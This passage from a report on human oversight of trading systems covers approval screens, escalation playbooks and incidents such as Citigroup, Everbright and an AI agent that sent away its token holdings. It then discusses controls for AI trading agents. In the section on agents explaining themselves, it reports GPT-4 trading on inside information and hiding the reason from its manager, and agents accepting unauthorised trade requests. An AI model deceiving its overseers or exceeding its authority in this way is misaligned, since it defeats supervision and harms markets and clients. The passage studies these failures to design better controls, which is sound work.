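Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to make people more selective. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically, and participants decided on the other ten. They approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on all 18. However, 18 requests in a session of about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how a reviewer would handle hundreds of alerts a day.

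### Judgment, or someone to blame

Critics argue that human approval mostly gives firms someone to blame. A firm can make an employee click "approve" on every trade, then point to that person's name in the log when a trade goes wrong. The approval may add little protection if the employee had 20 seconds to decide and could not see what the trade was for.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter condition, called tracing, under which it should be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The person covering the monitoring desk at Citigroup would be a poor candidate, because that desk did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from internal traders and was busy with clients when the market fell.

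The regulators described the trader's typing error as the immediate cause but fined Citigroup for its controls. An approval log may therefore do little to protect a firm from its regulator, although it could still harm the employee.

The opposing view is that people supply judgment that rules lack. Zhang rejected two proposals because of a belief about the chip industry that was not in AllPath's rules. The Citigroup trader recognised that the desk's exposure was wrong because they knew what it should have been.

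But software could have done some of this work. Citigroup could have compared the size of the hedge with the client's trade automatically, and Zhang could have written a rule against buying after a rally. The better argument for human judgment is that nobody can write down every relevant belief in advance. Zhang may not have thought to write that rule until the agent proposed buying after a rally.

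Human judgment can also make results worse. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites early evidence that investors who intervened more with an AI-powered adviser had worse returns for the risk they took. This is only an association, and some may have intervened because their investments were already doing badly.

On balance, approval is most useful when the reviewer knows something relevant that the system does not, such as a client's plans, and has time to use it. It is a poor defence against an order that is thousands of times too large, which a hard block can stop more reliably. The critics of approval are largely right about cases where the reviewer has neither extra knowledge nor time.

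A firm can test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately faulty orders to their queue, with a hard block to keep those orders from reaching the market. If reviewers reject 12 of 20, the firm can roughly estimate that they catch 60 per cent of such faults. It should also check a sample of the real orders they rejected to see how many were sound.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one example, the user told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copied the full invoice data into a file, then asked permission to send the auditor the file. The recipient and the type of action were both allowed, so a reviewer could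 recognise the problem only by knowing what was in the file.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
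| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants who saw more information approved fewer harmful requests, but reviewing took them more time and effort. They rated the workload of the two fuller screens at 43 to 44 points, compared with 27 for the short description. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the other fuller screen, but the plausible range was from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these screens. Only 20 people used each screen, and harmful requests were far more common in the study than faulty orders are on a real trading desk.

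The experiment and the Citigroup case both suggest that the screen should show an order's purpose next to its total effect. A screen that displayed "Planned hedge: $58 million. This order: $444 billion" would have made the mistake much harder to miss. If the software cannot calculate the total, it should display "price missing" and hold the order rather than fill in a number such as −1.

Alerts that share a cause should appear together. Citigroup's monitoring desk received 284 separate alerts, when one alert showing that a single trader was selling $189 billion would have been more useful. The largest problems should also come first. In 2018 the same monitoring system did not rank its alerts by value, so staff worked through them in sequence. They missed one of two offsetting orders until it was too late, which cost $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

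The information must also be current. AllPath's approval screen shows the price that triggered an order, the latest price and whether the market is open. For a rule change, it compares the agent's proposal with the current rules, in case they have changed since the proposal.

Rejecting an order should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a trader can approve an order with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the firm is encouraging approval. The firm could avoid this by putting the order on hold first and asking for a reason afterwards.

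Better screens take longer to read, so the firm has to plan for the extra time. At the median speeds in the experiment, a reviewer with 240 requests a day would spend about 65 minutes on the short descriptions and 133 minutes on the organised screens. None of these studies shows how many alerts a trading reviewer can handle safely. A firm would have to find out by tracking decision times, missed test orders and unanswered alerts as the workload changes. It should include holidays and staff absences, when the person covering may also be doing another job.

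## The escalation playbook, from first alarm to restart

An escalation playbook is a procedure, written in advance, that sets out who does what after an alarm, in what order and with what authority, so that someone who notices a faulty trade knows what to do next and whom to call. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system, so its engineers attempted repairs while the router kept trading.

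### Who may act at each step

The table divides a response into eight steps and suggests who at the bank from the earlier examples could act at each one. Some steps overlap in practice. For instance, a manager can take charge while operations staff are still checking the positions.

| Step | Who may act alone | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the exposure | Trader or monitoring staff on duty | Nobody |
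| 2. Contain it | Trader, monitoring staff or risk manager, to stop orders | Risk manager, before anyone closes a position |
| 3. Establish the true positions | Operations staff | Risk manager, if the records still differ |
| 4. Put one person in charge | Duty risk manager | Nobody, though a senior manager may take over later |
| 5. Notify | Person in charge, inside the firm | Compliance and legal staff, before any public statement |
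| 6. Repair | Engineers, on a copy of the system | A second engineer and the system's owner, before any live change |
| 7. Restart | Nobody | Trading, risk and technology |
| 8. Review | Risk department or internal audit | Senior management, before the review closes |

Stopping a system should need less authority than restarting it, because stopping a sound system usually just delays some trades. Restarting a faulty one may repeat the original loss before the firm has corrected its existing position.

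The Senior Supervisors Group wants firms to document and test "break glass" procedures for the worst cases. These automatically notify other people when someone takes an emergency action, so a junior employee can stop a system without permission.

In *SS5/18* (2018), a supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the UK's PRA expects the board or its risk committee to approve a framework that assigns an owner to the kill switch and sets up a process for reviewing incidents. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that in the draft, the PRA also asked for written kill-switch procedures. The PRA first wanted such documentation to be "immediately available" to everyone who oversees algorithms, but it dropped the word "immediately" in its *Policy Statement* (2018). The original wording suits an emergency better, because staff should not have to request the playbook during an incident.

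RTS 6 requires firms to have real-time monitoring and a kill function, and to give compliance staff direct access to that function or direct contact with someone who has it.

### Confirming the exposure

Before looking for the cause, the first person to respond needs to find out how large the exposure is, which direction it runs and whether it is still growing.

In the talk *Production Engineering When Trading Billions of Dollars a Day*, Mark Doss describes a realistic incident at the trading firm Jane Street, assembled from several real ones. The firm has an alert for trades that look too profitable, since a surprisingly good price often means the firm has misunderstood something. At 9:31 a.m., a minute after the market opened, many traders each received one of these alerts, and none of them could tell that the problem was widespread. At 9:32, a second alert, triggered by the number of first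 alerts, went to the team that runs the order engine, the program that sends orders to the exchange. The engine halted automatically, before anyone knew what was wrong.

If the automatic stop fails, somebody has to decide on incomplete information. The playbook should therefore set a deadline for confirming an exposure, after which staff should treat any unexplained alarm as real.

### Five ways to contain a fault

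A firm can contain a fault in several ways, and each can backfire.

| Option | When it helps | When it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel open orders | Faulty orders are waiting in the market | Some of the orders would have corrected the position, or the system replaces them at once |
| Block new orders | The system keeps producing faulty orders | The block also stops the people trying to correct the position |
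| Freeze positions | Nobody knows what the firm holds | The position is a hedge and the price is moving |
| Close positions | The firm never wanted the position | The position offsets another risk, or there are too few buyers |
| Hand over to a simpler system | The exposure needs constant adjustment | The simpler system uses the same faulty data, or staff have never practised with it |

The right choice depends on what the position is for. Consider again the bank that sold call options on 1,000,000 shares. With the share at €100 and delta at 0.50, it holds 500,000 shares as a hedge. The price then jumps to €105 and delta rises to 0.65, so the bank needs 650,000 shares. If the price keeps rising, the bank's loss is roughly:

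loss = (shares needed − shares held) × further rise in price

| State of the hedge | Shares held | Shares missing | Loss for each further €1 rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program bought 150,000 shares, as it should | 650,000 | 0 | About zero |
| Program froze | 500,000 | 150,000 | About €0.15 million |
| Program sold 150,000 shares by mistake | 350,000 | 300,000 | About €0.30 million |
| Bank closed the whole hedge | 0 | 650,000 | About €0.65 million |

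These figures are slightly too low because delta keeps rising with the price. If delta rises by another 0.03 over the next €1 increase in price, as it has on average so far, each loss is about €15,000 larger.

Closing everything is the worst choice here, although it may sound the most cautious. A manager who sees 350,000 shares in the account of a malfunctioning program might want to sell them all. That would more than double the bank's exposure to a rising price, because the options it sold would still be outstanding. The bank would profit if the price fell, but the hedge was supposed to prevent it from betting on the share price. Also buying back the options would remove the risk entirely, but their owners might demand a high price or refuse to sell.

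After the mistaken sale, the bank should cancel the program's remaining sell orders and block the program, but leave its traders free to buy the 300,000 shares they need. If the price is rising by 5 cents a minute, this shortfall costs the bank €15,000 a minute at first. Buying the shares evenly over 20 minutes would add about €150,000 in losses, but buying them all at once could push the price up sharply.

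The traders could also hand the hedge to a simpler program that uses a delta entered by a person and buys at most, say, 10,000 shares at a time. This works only if the program doesn't get its prices and holdings from the failed system.

The ranking would be different if the bank held no options and had bought 300,000 shares by mistake. Freezing would leave it with an unwanted bet, so selling the shares gradually would usually be sensible, provided the bank could legally trade at that point.

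### Establishing the true positions

The system that caused an incident is a poor source for the firm's current holdings. If the bank's record still shows 500,000 shares after the mistaken sale, a trader will buy 150,000 and think the hedge is complete. The bank will actually hold only 500,000 shares, 150,000 fewer than the hedge requires.

Operations staff should instead start from the trades that the exchange or broker has confirmed and check the result against the clearing house's records. They also need a list of open orders. An order can trade while a request to cancel it is on its way, so they should not treat it as cancelled until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

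Firms cannot count on the exchange to undo a mistake. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* compares earlier cases. In 2005, large mistaken trades by Fubon Securities in Taiwan and Mizuho Securities in Japan were not cancelled, and the firms bore the losses. After Knight's fault in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only trades priced at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. Cancellation is easier to justify when the price is obviously wrong than when a firm has bought too much at a normal price.

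Some exchanges have special procedures for large errors. Under its *Large-Scale Error Trade Handling Procedures*, Hong Kong's exchange operator, HKEX, considers the number of trades, trading partners and contract series involved.

While the firm waits for a decision, it should calculate its position with and without the disputed trades. Suppose the bank buys 300,000 shares to repair its hedge, and the exchange then cancels the mistaken sale of 150,000. The bank ends up with 800,000 shares, 150,000 more than it needs.

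### Putting one person in charge

In the Jane Street example, the engineers' first explanation was wrong. They looked up what had changed that morning and found new code for handling prices, which seemed a likely cause. The same code was running on many other order engines, so they discussed whether to halt those as well.

Then traders joined the call and reported that prices looked out of date. The market data team found that some prices were from the previous day's close. The exchange had announced two weeks earlier that it would split its data feed, and the firm had wrongly decided that it did not need to act. The new code had not caused the problem. The team kept the affected engine halted and left the others running.

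One person has to make such decisions, because the traders, engineers and data specialists on the call each know only part of the problem. At the bank, this could be the duty risk manager, who does not depend on the desk's profits and can leave the repairs to others. This person should also write down each decision and its time to help the next shift and the later review.

Doss regards Knight's attempt to undo its update as an understandable mistake, since engineers usually suspect whatever changed most recently. The person in charge can guard against this by asking what else could explain the evidence and what would happen if the proposed repair were wrong.

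### Everbright Securities hedges before telling the market

At 11:02 a.m. on August 16, 2013, a trader at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities sent a batch of share purchases worth at most 2 million yuan, well within the trader's daily limit of 80 million yuan. A teaching case by Zhang Qiang of Northwest Normal University, *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, reproduces the firm's account of what followed. At 11:05 a software flaw generated 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds. A second flaw kept the software from properly checking them against the available funds.

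The orders were worth 23.4 billion yuan, almost 300 times the trader's limit. Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares before the trader stopped the program, and Shanghai's main share index rose 5.96 per cent within minutes. According to the firm, the trader cancelled the remaining orders in bulk and shut down the program at 11:07. However, the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that the firm had to cut the power to stop the trading.

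An internal rule required staff to hedge after a system fault, so the trader began selling share index futures, a position that would gain value if the index fell. By the lunch break at 11:30, the firm had sold 253 contracts, according to its own count. Four executives then agreed to hedge on a much larger scale. That afternoon the firm sold another 6,877 contracts. It also converted almost 1.9 billion yuan of the shares into exchange-traded funds and sold those.

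The public still did not know about the fault. The exchange had phoned Everbright's managers and its head of compliance at 11:07, but those it reached were out of the office or knew too little to explain. During the lunch break the board secretary, Mei Jian, denied reports of a trading error. Everbright disclosed the problem at 2:19 p.m., more than three hours after the trader had noticed it.

People who traded with Everbright that afternoon did not know that a software fault had caused the rise. Many investors had bought shares as the index climbed, and Chinese rules did not allow them to sell those shares until the next trading day.

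#### The penalties and the court rulings

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) ruled that the afternoon trades were insider trading, but it did not punish the morning hedges as such. It confiscated the 87.2 million yuan that Everbright had made and fined the firm five times as much, for a total of about 523 million yuan ($86 million). It also fined the four executives 600,000 yuan each and banned them for life from the securities and futures industries (Cai, 2013, *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*). It fined Mei 200,000 yuan for denying the error before establishing the facts.

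Yang Jianbo, one of the four and the head of the trading department, sued the regulator in 2014. Yang argued that a trading error was not inside information and that the trades followed the department's normal hedging strategy, according to Asian Legal Business. Yang also claimed that officials had known about the hedging plan beforehand and had not objected. A Beijing court ruled against Yang, and a higher court upheld the decision, as reported in Shanghai Daily's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator*.

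Investors also sued Everbright, and in October 2015 a Shanghai court ordered it to pay 660,000 yuan to 18 of them, according to China Daily's *Everbright Securities ordered to compensate over insider trading* (2015). Weinland reported in *Chinese court orders Everbright Securities to pay out over trading glitch* that the same court had already awarded six others a total of 296,124 yuan.

#### Whether to hedge or disclose first

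The CSRC said Everbright should have stopped trading until the public knew the real reason for the rise. Wu Xiaoling, a former vice-governor of China's central bank, told China Daily (2014) that the firm should have admitted its mistake immediately and then hedged.

Yang's argument has some force as risk management. Everbright had never meant to buy the shares, and each 1 per cent fall in their value would have cost it about 73 million yuan. But the hedges passed some of that risk to people who did not know what Everbright knew. They were also a bad bargain for the firm, since the penalty was as large as the loss from a fall of about 7 per cent in the shares.

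The ruling does not require a bank to issue a statement before correcting every hedge. Everbright's error had moved the whole market, and knowing about it would have changed what other investors were willing to pay. A mistaken sale of 150,000 shares in a heavily traded company might have no such effect. The law also varies between countries.

Compliance staff should quickly decide whether news of the error could move the price. If it could, the firm should disclose the error before trading to reduce its position. An internal rule that tells traders to hedge after a fault, as Everbright's did, needs to include this check.

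The person in charge also has to tell senior management, the exchange and any affected clients. Compliance staff should separately work out whether a legal reporting deadline has started. Only one person should speak to the press. Until the firm knows the facts, saying "we are investigating" is safer than issuing a denial.

### Repairing and restarting the system

Engineers should copy the logs, settings and code before they change anything, because even an honest repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. According to media reports that Zhang Qiang cites, Everbright's programmers altered its trading software overnight after the incident, and investigators suspected that they wanted to shift the blame to an outside supplier.

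An engineer should start the repair on a copy of the system, using the inputs that caused the fault. A second engineer can then check the change and confirm that it has reached every server, which nobody did at Knight.

A repaired program can still cause a new incident if it restarts with old information. Suppose the bank's traders have bought the missing 300,000 shares by hand, but the program still records a holding of 350,000. It will buy another 300,000, leaving the bank with 950,000 shares when it needs 650,000. Each €1 fall in the price would cost the bank about €0.30 million on the excess shares. Staff should load the reconciled holding and clear old orders before they switch the program on.

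Jane Street's order engine avoids part of this problem by rejecting orders while it is halted instead of storing them. Trading systems then have to resend any orders that are still needed. If the engine stored orders, it might restart by sending a queue of them based on prices from half an hour earlier.

Trading, risk and technology staff should each have to agree to a restart, because trading staff check whether the hedge is right, risk staff check whether the limits are in force, and technology staff check whether the repair works. They can then treat the program like a new algorithm and start it with small orders and tight limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that firms already introduced new algorithms slowly, and it praised those that sent small pilot trades and examined them closely.

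Firms do not always need a complete explanation before restarting. In the Jane Street example, engineers connected the missing part of the data feed, switched the engine back on and saw no new alerts. They investigated afterwards why the software had failed to mark the old prices as out of date. This was a reasonable risk because they had removed the immediate cause and the alert that caught the problem was still working. If the fault returns, the next restart should need approval from someone more senior.

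### An illustrative one-page playbook

The table is an example for the bank's hedge, not a recommended standard. "Gap" means the difference between the number of shares the bank holds and the number it needs, which the risk department calculates from the broker's records. Deadlines run from the alarm.

| Level | Trigger | Automatic action | Person | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap above 10,000 shares that has not shrunk for 2 minutes, or no new price for 30 seconds | Record the event and alert the desk | Options trader | Explain the alarm within 10 minutes |
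| 2 | Gap above 50,000 shares that has not shrunk for 1 minute | Block the program's orders that would widen the gap | Options trader, with the duty risk manager informed | Confirm the exposure within 5 minutes |
| 3 | Gap above 100,000 shares that has not shrunk for 30 seconds, or a holding that does not match the broker's record | Cancel the program's open orders and block new ones | Duty risk manager | Take charge within 2 minutes and establish the true holding within 15 |
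| 4 | Gap above 500,000 shares, or faulty orders that may have moved the market or harmed clients | Cancel the desk's automated orders and block new ones, but leave manual trading available | Chief risk officer and head of compliance | Join within 5 minutes and decide on disclosure within 15, before anyone trades to reduce a faulty position |

The first three levels apply only if the gap has stopped shrinking, because even a program that is working correctly would have a gap of 150,000 shares just after the price jumps from €100 to €105. If the program starts buying at once, there is no incident.

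The frozen hedge and the mistaken sale would both reach level 3. Closing the hedge entirely would create a gap of 650,000 shares and take the bank to level 4, so under the playbook this attempt at containment would be a more serious incident than the original fault.

The bank can check the deadlines against how fast it would lose money. If 300,000 shares are missing and the price is rising by 5 cents a minute, taking the full 15 minutes to establish the true holding would cost about €225,000. If that is more than the bank can accept, it needs faster access to its broker's records or a lower trigger.

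An alarm that nobody answers in time should move up a level automatically. At Citigroup in 2022, one team's email about suspended orders went unanswered for hours. The playbook also needs a named deputy for each role, with a phone number that works outside office hours.

### How prepared firms are

The FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, for its August 2025 review. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses often concerned who was responsible for what. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, and some firms had not documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff also did not understand the technology well enough to challenge the traders.

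These gaps would matter most during an incident. A firm with excellent limits may still lose several minutes finding out who can switch off an algorithm. Some firms also had only a few staff to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, so an incident could add to a queue that was already too long.

The review is weak evidence of how well firms would respond in an emergency. It does not give the number of firms with each weakness or discuss kill functions or restarts. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). By September 2025, it had made no further data requests to check on progress.

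Research on AI incidents gives firms a better vocabulary for recording how they respond. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract responses from media reports on 9,705 entries in three public databases. They classified the responses to 6,893 of these entries into 32 types in eight categories.

Their scheme separates restricting a system, recovering from an incident and investigating its cause, so a temporary shutdown followed by a restart gets two labels. Denial has its own category because it may protect a firm's reputation while delaying a remedy. Mei's statement to the press would go there, and the trader's decision to shut down the program would be labeled separately. A firm could add these labels to its incident log, since the fields described earlier, such as the cause and the failed control, do not record what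 staff did next.

The taxonomy cannot show which response works best, because Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what organisations reportedly did or promised without checking whether they did it or whether it helped. Public reports also tend to cover lawsuits and fines more than engineering repairs. A firm choosing between freezing a position and handing it to a simpler system would learn more from its own drills.

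### Drills and reviews

A drill measures how long people take to detect a fault, decide what to do and act. The bank could test its playbook on a copy of its hedging system, with the share at €105 and delta at 0.65. The system's record would show 500,000 shares and the broker's record 350,000. A trader who checks only the system's record will buy 150,000 shares, while one who checks both will buy 300,000. The bank should also time how long the trader takes to find someone with access to the kill function.

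Some drills should take place on holidays or when the usual manager is away. RTS 6 requires firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A firm can also design a drill in which the most obvious explanation is wrong, as it was at Jane Street, to see whether the person in charge considers others.

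Drills carry their own risks. Knight's $7.5 million loss in October 2011 began when a desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Every drill should therefore end with a check that live systems are using live data and that all limits are back in force.

People reviewing a real incident can overlook slow detection when the response was fast. The staff in Doss's example identified the problem within minutes, but by 9:31 the firm had already missed its chance to trade properly at the market open, one of the busiest times of the day. The review would therefore cover whether an alert before the open could have caught the old prices 20 minutes earlier.

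That incident also had two causes. Staff had misjudged the exchange's notice, and the software that should have marked the prices as out of date contained a bug. Nobody had found the bug because that part of the software had never run in a real incident. Correcting the feed settings would fix only that day's problem, while a broader review would look for other safeguards the firm had never exercised.

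Everbright made another error on August 19, the next trading day, when its bond desk offered to sell bonds with a face value of 10 million yuan at too high a yield, and therefore too low a price. Another firm accepted. The desk was in a different department and had not used the faulty arbitrage software. A review limited to that software would not have examined whether any desk could send an obviously wrong order without a check.

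The Senior Supervisors Group advises firms to share lessons with the whole organisation and to tell the board about near misses that expose critical weaknesses. The review should name an owner and a deadline for each repair. Someone outside the affected desk should then try to reproduce the fault on other systems, including those that have never failed.

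## Which parts of financial practice carry over to AI decisions

The escalation playbook assumes that staff can find out what a system did, repair it and check that the repair worked. Most of the practices behind it come from incidents with conventional software, such as Knight Capital's router. The argument for reusing them with trading agents rests on four premises:

1. Staff can inspect the logic behind a decision.
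2. Everything the system knows about its own position is in the firm's books, which staff reconcile every day.
3. The version the firm tested is the one that is running, and it does the same thing again when given the same inputs.
4. Failures at different firms are largely independent, so each firm can deal with its own.

Ren and colleagues argue that existing rules on algorithms, models and records depend on the first three, and that agents break all three. The fourth matters because almost every control described so far belongs to a single firm.

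Some controls don't depend on these premises. A hard block on orders above 100,000 shares works the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model produced the order. In one test that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent with direct access to trading accepted all 36 unauthorised requests, and an agent with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20. When the agent could only propose trades and an ordinary program checked each one, the system accepted none of the unauthorised requests and still passed all 8 legitimate ones. The test was small and its designers ran it themselves, but it supports keeping limits outside the model.

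The premises matter more when staff investigate a fault, test a repair or approve a restart, because they need to know why the system acted as it did.

### When the agent explains itself

An investigator can trace an order from a fixed-rule program to a line of code, but an order from an AI trading agent comes with a written explanation instead, which may be wrong. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers had the language model GPT-4 play a stressed trader and gave it inside information. It traded on the information in most runs and seldom gave its manager the true reason. In another study, models' explanations of which inputs had mattered in financial classification tasks did not match what had driven their decisions.

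Ren and colleagues treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test against other records. Their framework, FinAO (Finance Agent Oversight), lists ten kinds of record that a reviewer might need. They illustrate it with an invented case. On Day 1, an agent reads in an altered headline that analysts have upgraded the chip company Nvidia. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, then buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 starts a review.

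| Record | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent expected the upgrade to raise the price and was 90 per cent confident |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline arrived on Day 1, but the original news source never carried it |
| Model version and settings | Which model and prompt produced each order |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed the belief to the one that traded |
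| Results over time | Earlier decisions made with 90 per cent confidence were right 60 per cent of the time |
| State and memory | The agent stored the belief on Day 1 and used it on Days 3 and 5 |
| Link from order to intent | The belief and the authorisation behind the Day 5 order |
| Human intervention | Who approved the Day 5 order |
| External records | The broker shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's record shows 3,000 |
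| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent places the Day 5 order again, with and without the headline |

At a minimum, a reviewer needs the inputs, the reasoning, the model version, the link from order to intent, and any human intervention. None of the surveyed studies recorded all five, so none recorded all ten items. The most any study recorded was three of the five. The survey covers published research, and some firms may keep better records than researchers do. Ren and colleagues also call their coding provisional, partly because they could read some studies only in summary.

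Financial record-keeping carries over, but AI decisions require more records. US brokers that keep electronic records must either store them in a form nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that can recreate the originals. These rules do not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning count as records. A firm should keep them anyway, where the agent cannot edit them, because a log that the agent can rewrite is no more reliable than the agent's own explanation of what it did.

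Even good logs may not show where a fault began. On a benchmark of non-financial tasks that teams of AI agents had failed, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent. A firm that records where each incident began will probably have to enter "unknown" more often for agents than for conventional software.

### An agent that lost track of its balance

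On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on the social network X a small amount of a cryptocurrency token but sent its entire holding. Its operator, an OpenAI employee, had given it $50,000 a few days earlier and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the agent put the loss from the transfer at about $250,000.

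In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the operator, pashpashpash, traces the error to a crash. Someone had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5 per cent of the supply. The agent knew about this holding only from its current conversation and had never saved it to a file. Then a tool name longer than 200 characters made the conversation impossible to load, and the operator had to start a new one.

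The operator told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent relearned its habits, including buying tokens for people who asked for money, but did not learn its wallet balance. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its wallet only afterwards. The wallet held 52 million tokens, and the agent mistook all of them for its new purchase and sent them.

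Before the software compressed a long conversation, it prompted the agent to save important facts to guard against such memory loss. The crash bypassed this step.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) classifies the transfer as an AI incident that harmed property and values it at $441,000, while the operator estimated about $450,000. Any figure is uncertain, because selling 5 per cent of a token's supply would probably have lowered its price.

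The accounts also differ on the cause. The OECD's AI-generated entry attributes the error to a misread request, and Finder describes a misread instruction. The operator's account is more convincing because it explains where the 52 million tokens came from and why the agent did not recognise them. The cause affects the repair, since clearer instructions might help an agent that misreads requests but would not restore a missing balance.

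Two ordinary financial controls could have prevented the loss. The transfer was about 1,500 times the size of the purchase at the operator's valuation, and a hard block on transfers above $1,000 would have stopped it. The operator could also have treated the new conversation as a restart and loaded the reconciled holding first, as the playbook requires for a hedging program. Daily reconciliation would have been too slow because the agent made the mistake within one session. A firm should check an agent's holdings against the broker's records after every restart and before any large trade.

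Reconciliation can check only the parts of an agent's memory that outside records cover. A broker can confirm that a firm owns 2,800 shares, but no outside record can confirm a belief such as "the outlook is positive". Ren and colleagues report that corrupted agent memory has caused large losses in simulations without triggering ordinary risk controls. A firm can at least record where each stored belief came from and which orders used it. If the source turns out to be false, staff can withdraw the belief and review the affected orders without undoing unrelated trades.

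### What counts as a material change

Financial firms normally test an algorithm before using it and again after a material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Firms must approve, time-stamp and record every material change. ESMA considers it good practice to retest after six kinds of change. The last column of the table applies these six kinds to a trading agent.

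| Kind of change | ESMA's examples | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | The agent writes itself a new rule for buying |
| Execution | Order types, order splitting or routing | The agent gets a tool for placing a new type of order |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | The agent starts trading options |
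| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic or alerts | A manager raises the agent's loss limit |
| External dependencies | Suppliers, data feeds, trading systems or access | The firm moves to a different supplier's model |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | The supplier retrains the model |

ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests an agent only when its average order size changes by more than 5 per cent in a week. If the average grows by 2 per cent a week, the firm never retests the agent, even though the average order is 67 per cent larger after 26 weeks.

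#### Agents that revise their own rules

An agent that rewrites its own trading rules could make a material change every night, since ESMA's definition of a material change doesn't depend on who makes it. The agent loses much of its ability to adapt if the firm tests and approves each new rule before use, but without those checks, unwanted rules can take effect, like those Zhang later removed from AllPath.

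A firm could instead test a range of settings in advance and let the agent move within it. For example, the agent might set a buying threshold anywhere between a 3 and a 6 per cent fall in price. A threshold of 7 per cent, or a new kind of rule, would count as a new version and wait for approval. This works for numerical settings, but a firm cannot test every sentence an agent might write into its memory.

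#### Models that a supplier updates

Ren and colleagues note that suppliers update the models they host, sometimes without notice, so a firm may no longer be using the version it tested. Suppliers' descriptions of their models can also be wrong. In one study, the knowledge of six models from 2026 ended three to six months earlier than their suppliers stated.

An EU investment firm is responsible for the algorithms it buys, but if a supplier can replace the model overnight, the firm cannot show that it tested the version that traded. It should therefore seek a contract that fixes the version and requires notice before any replacement. If the supplier refuses, the firm can run its own tests every day and suspend the agent when the results change.

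### Testing a system that does not repeat itself

A frozen model can still make different decisions when given the same input. Ren and colleagues cite a study that ran agents more than 4,700 times on repeated inputs in three financial tasks. No model was both highly repeatable and accurate. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42 per cent accurate. The most advanced models were repeatable 50 to 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy varied.

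Firms can still use replay, but they need to run each test many times. If an unchanged agent gives the same answer as before in 90 per cent of reruns, about 20 answers in 200 test cases will differ by chance. If 24 differ after a supplier's update, the firm has little evidence that the agent has changed, but if 60 differ, it almost certainly has.

Rerunning the agent can also help an investigator find the cause of a disputed order. If the agent places the order in 45 of 50 reruns with an altered headline and in 3 of 50 without it, the headline probably led to the order. The agent's written explanation could not establish this on its own.

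A repair needs more testing for the same reason. If a fault appears in 10 per cent of runs, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten. Engineers would need 29 clean runs in a row to be about 95 per cent confident that the fault rate had fallen below 10 per cent. Even that rate would be far too high for a fault that could lose the firm millions, so it should also keep a hard limit on losses.

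### When agents at many firms make the same mistake

Failures at different firms have never been fully independent. In May 2010, many automated systems reacted to the same falling prices. An outage at a shared supplier can also affect dozens of firms. AI models may make failures more closely linked, because firms that built their systems separately can now rent the same model and read the same news.

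Suppose ten firms each use an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly selling a large holding on any given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five agents make the mistake on the same day is about one in 41 million. If all ten agents share the same fault, the chance is one in 100.

Wang and Saxena summarise findings that suggest AI models share errors. Different language models tend to get the same questions wrong, and eight models' share-price predictions moved together. In a simulated market, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models acted more alike. A firm therefore cannot assume that switching suppliers will make its agent's errors independent of its competitors'.

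In another study, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what this implies if every pair of forecasters is equally correlated:

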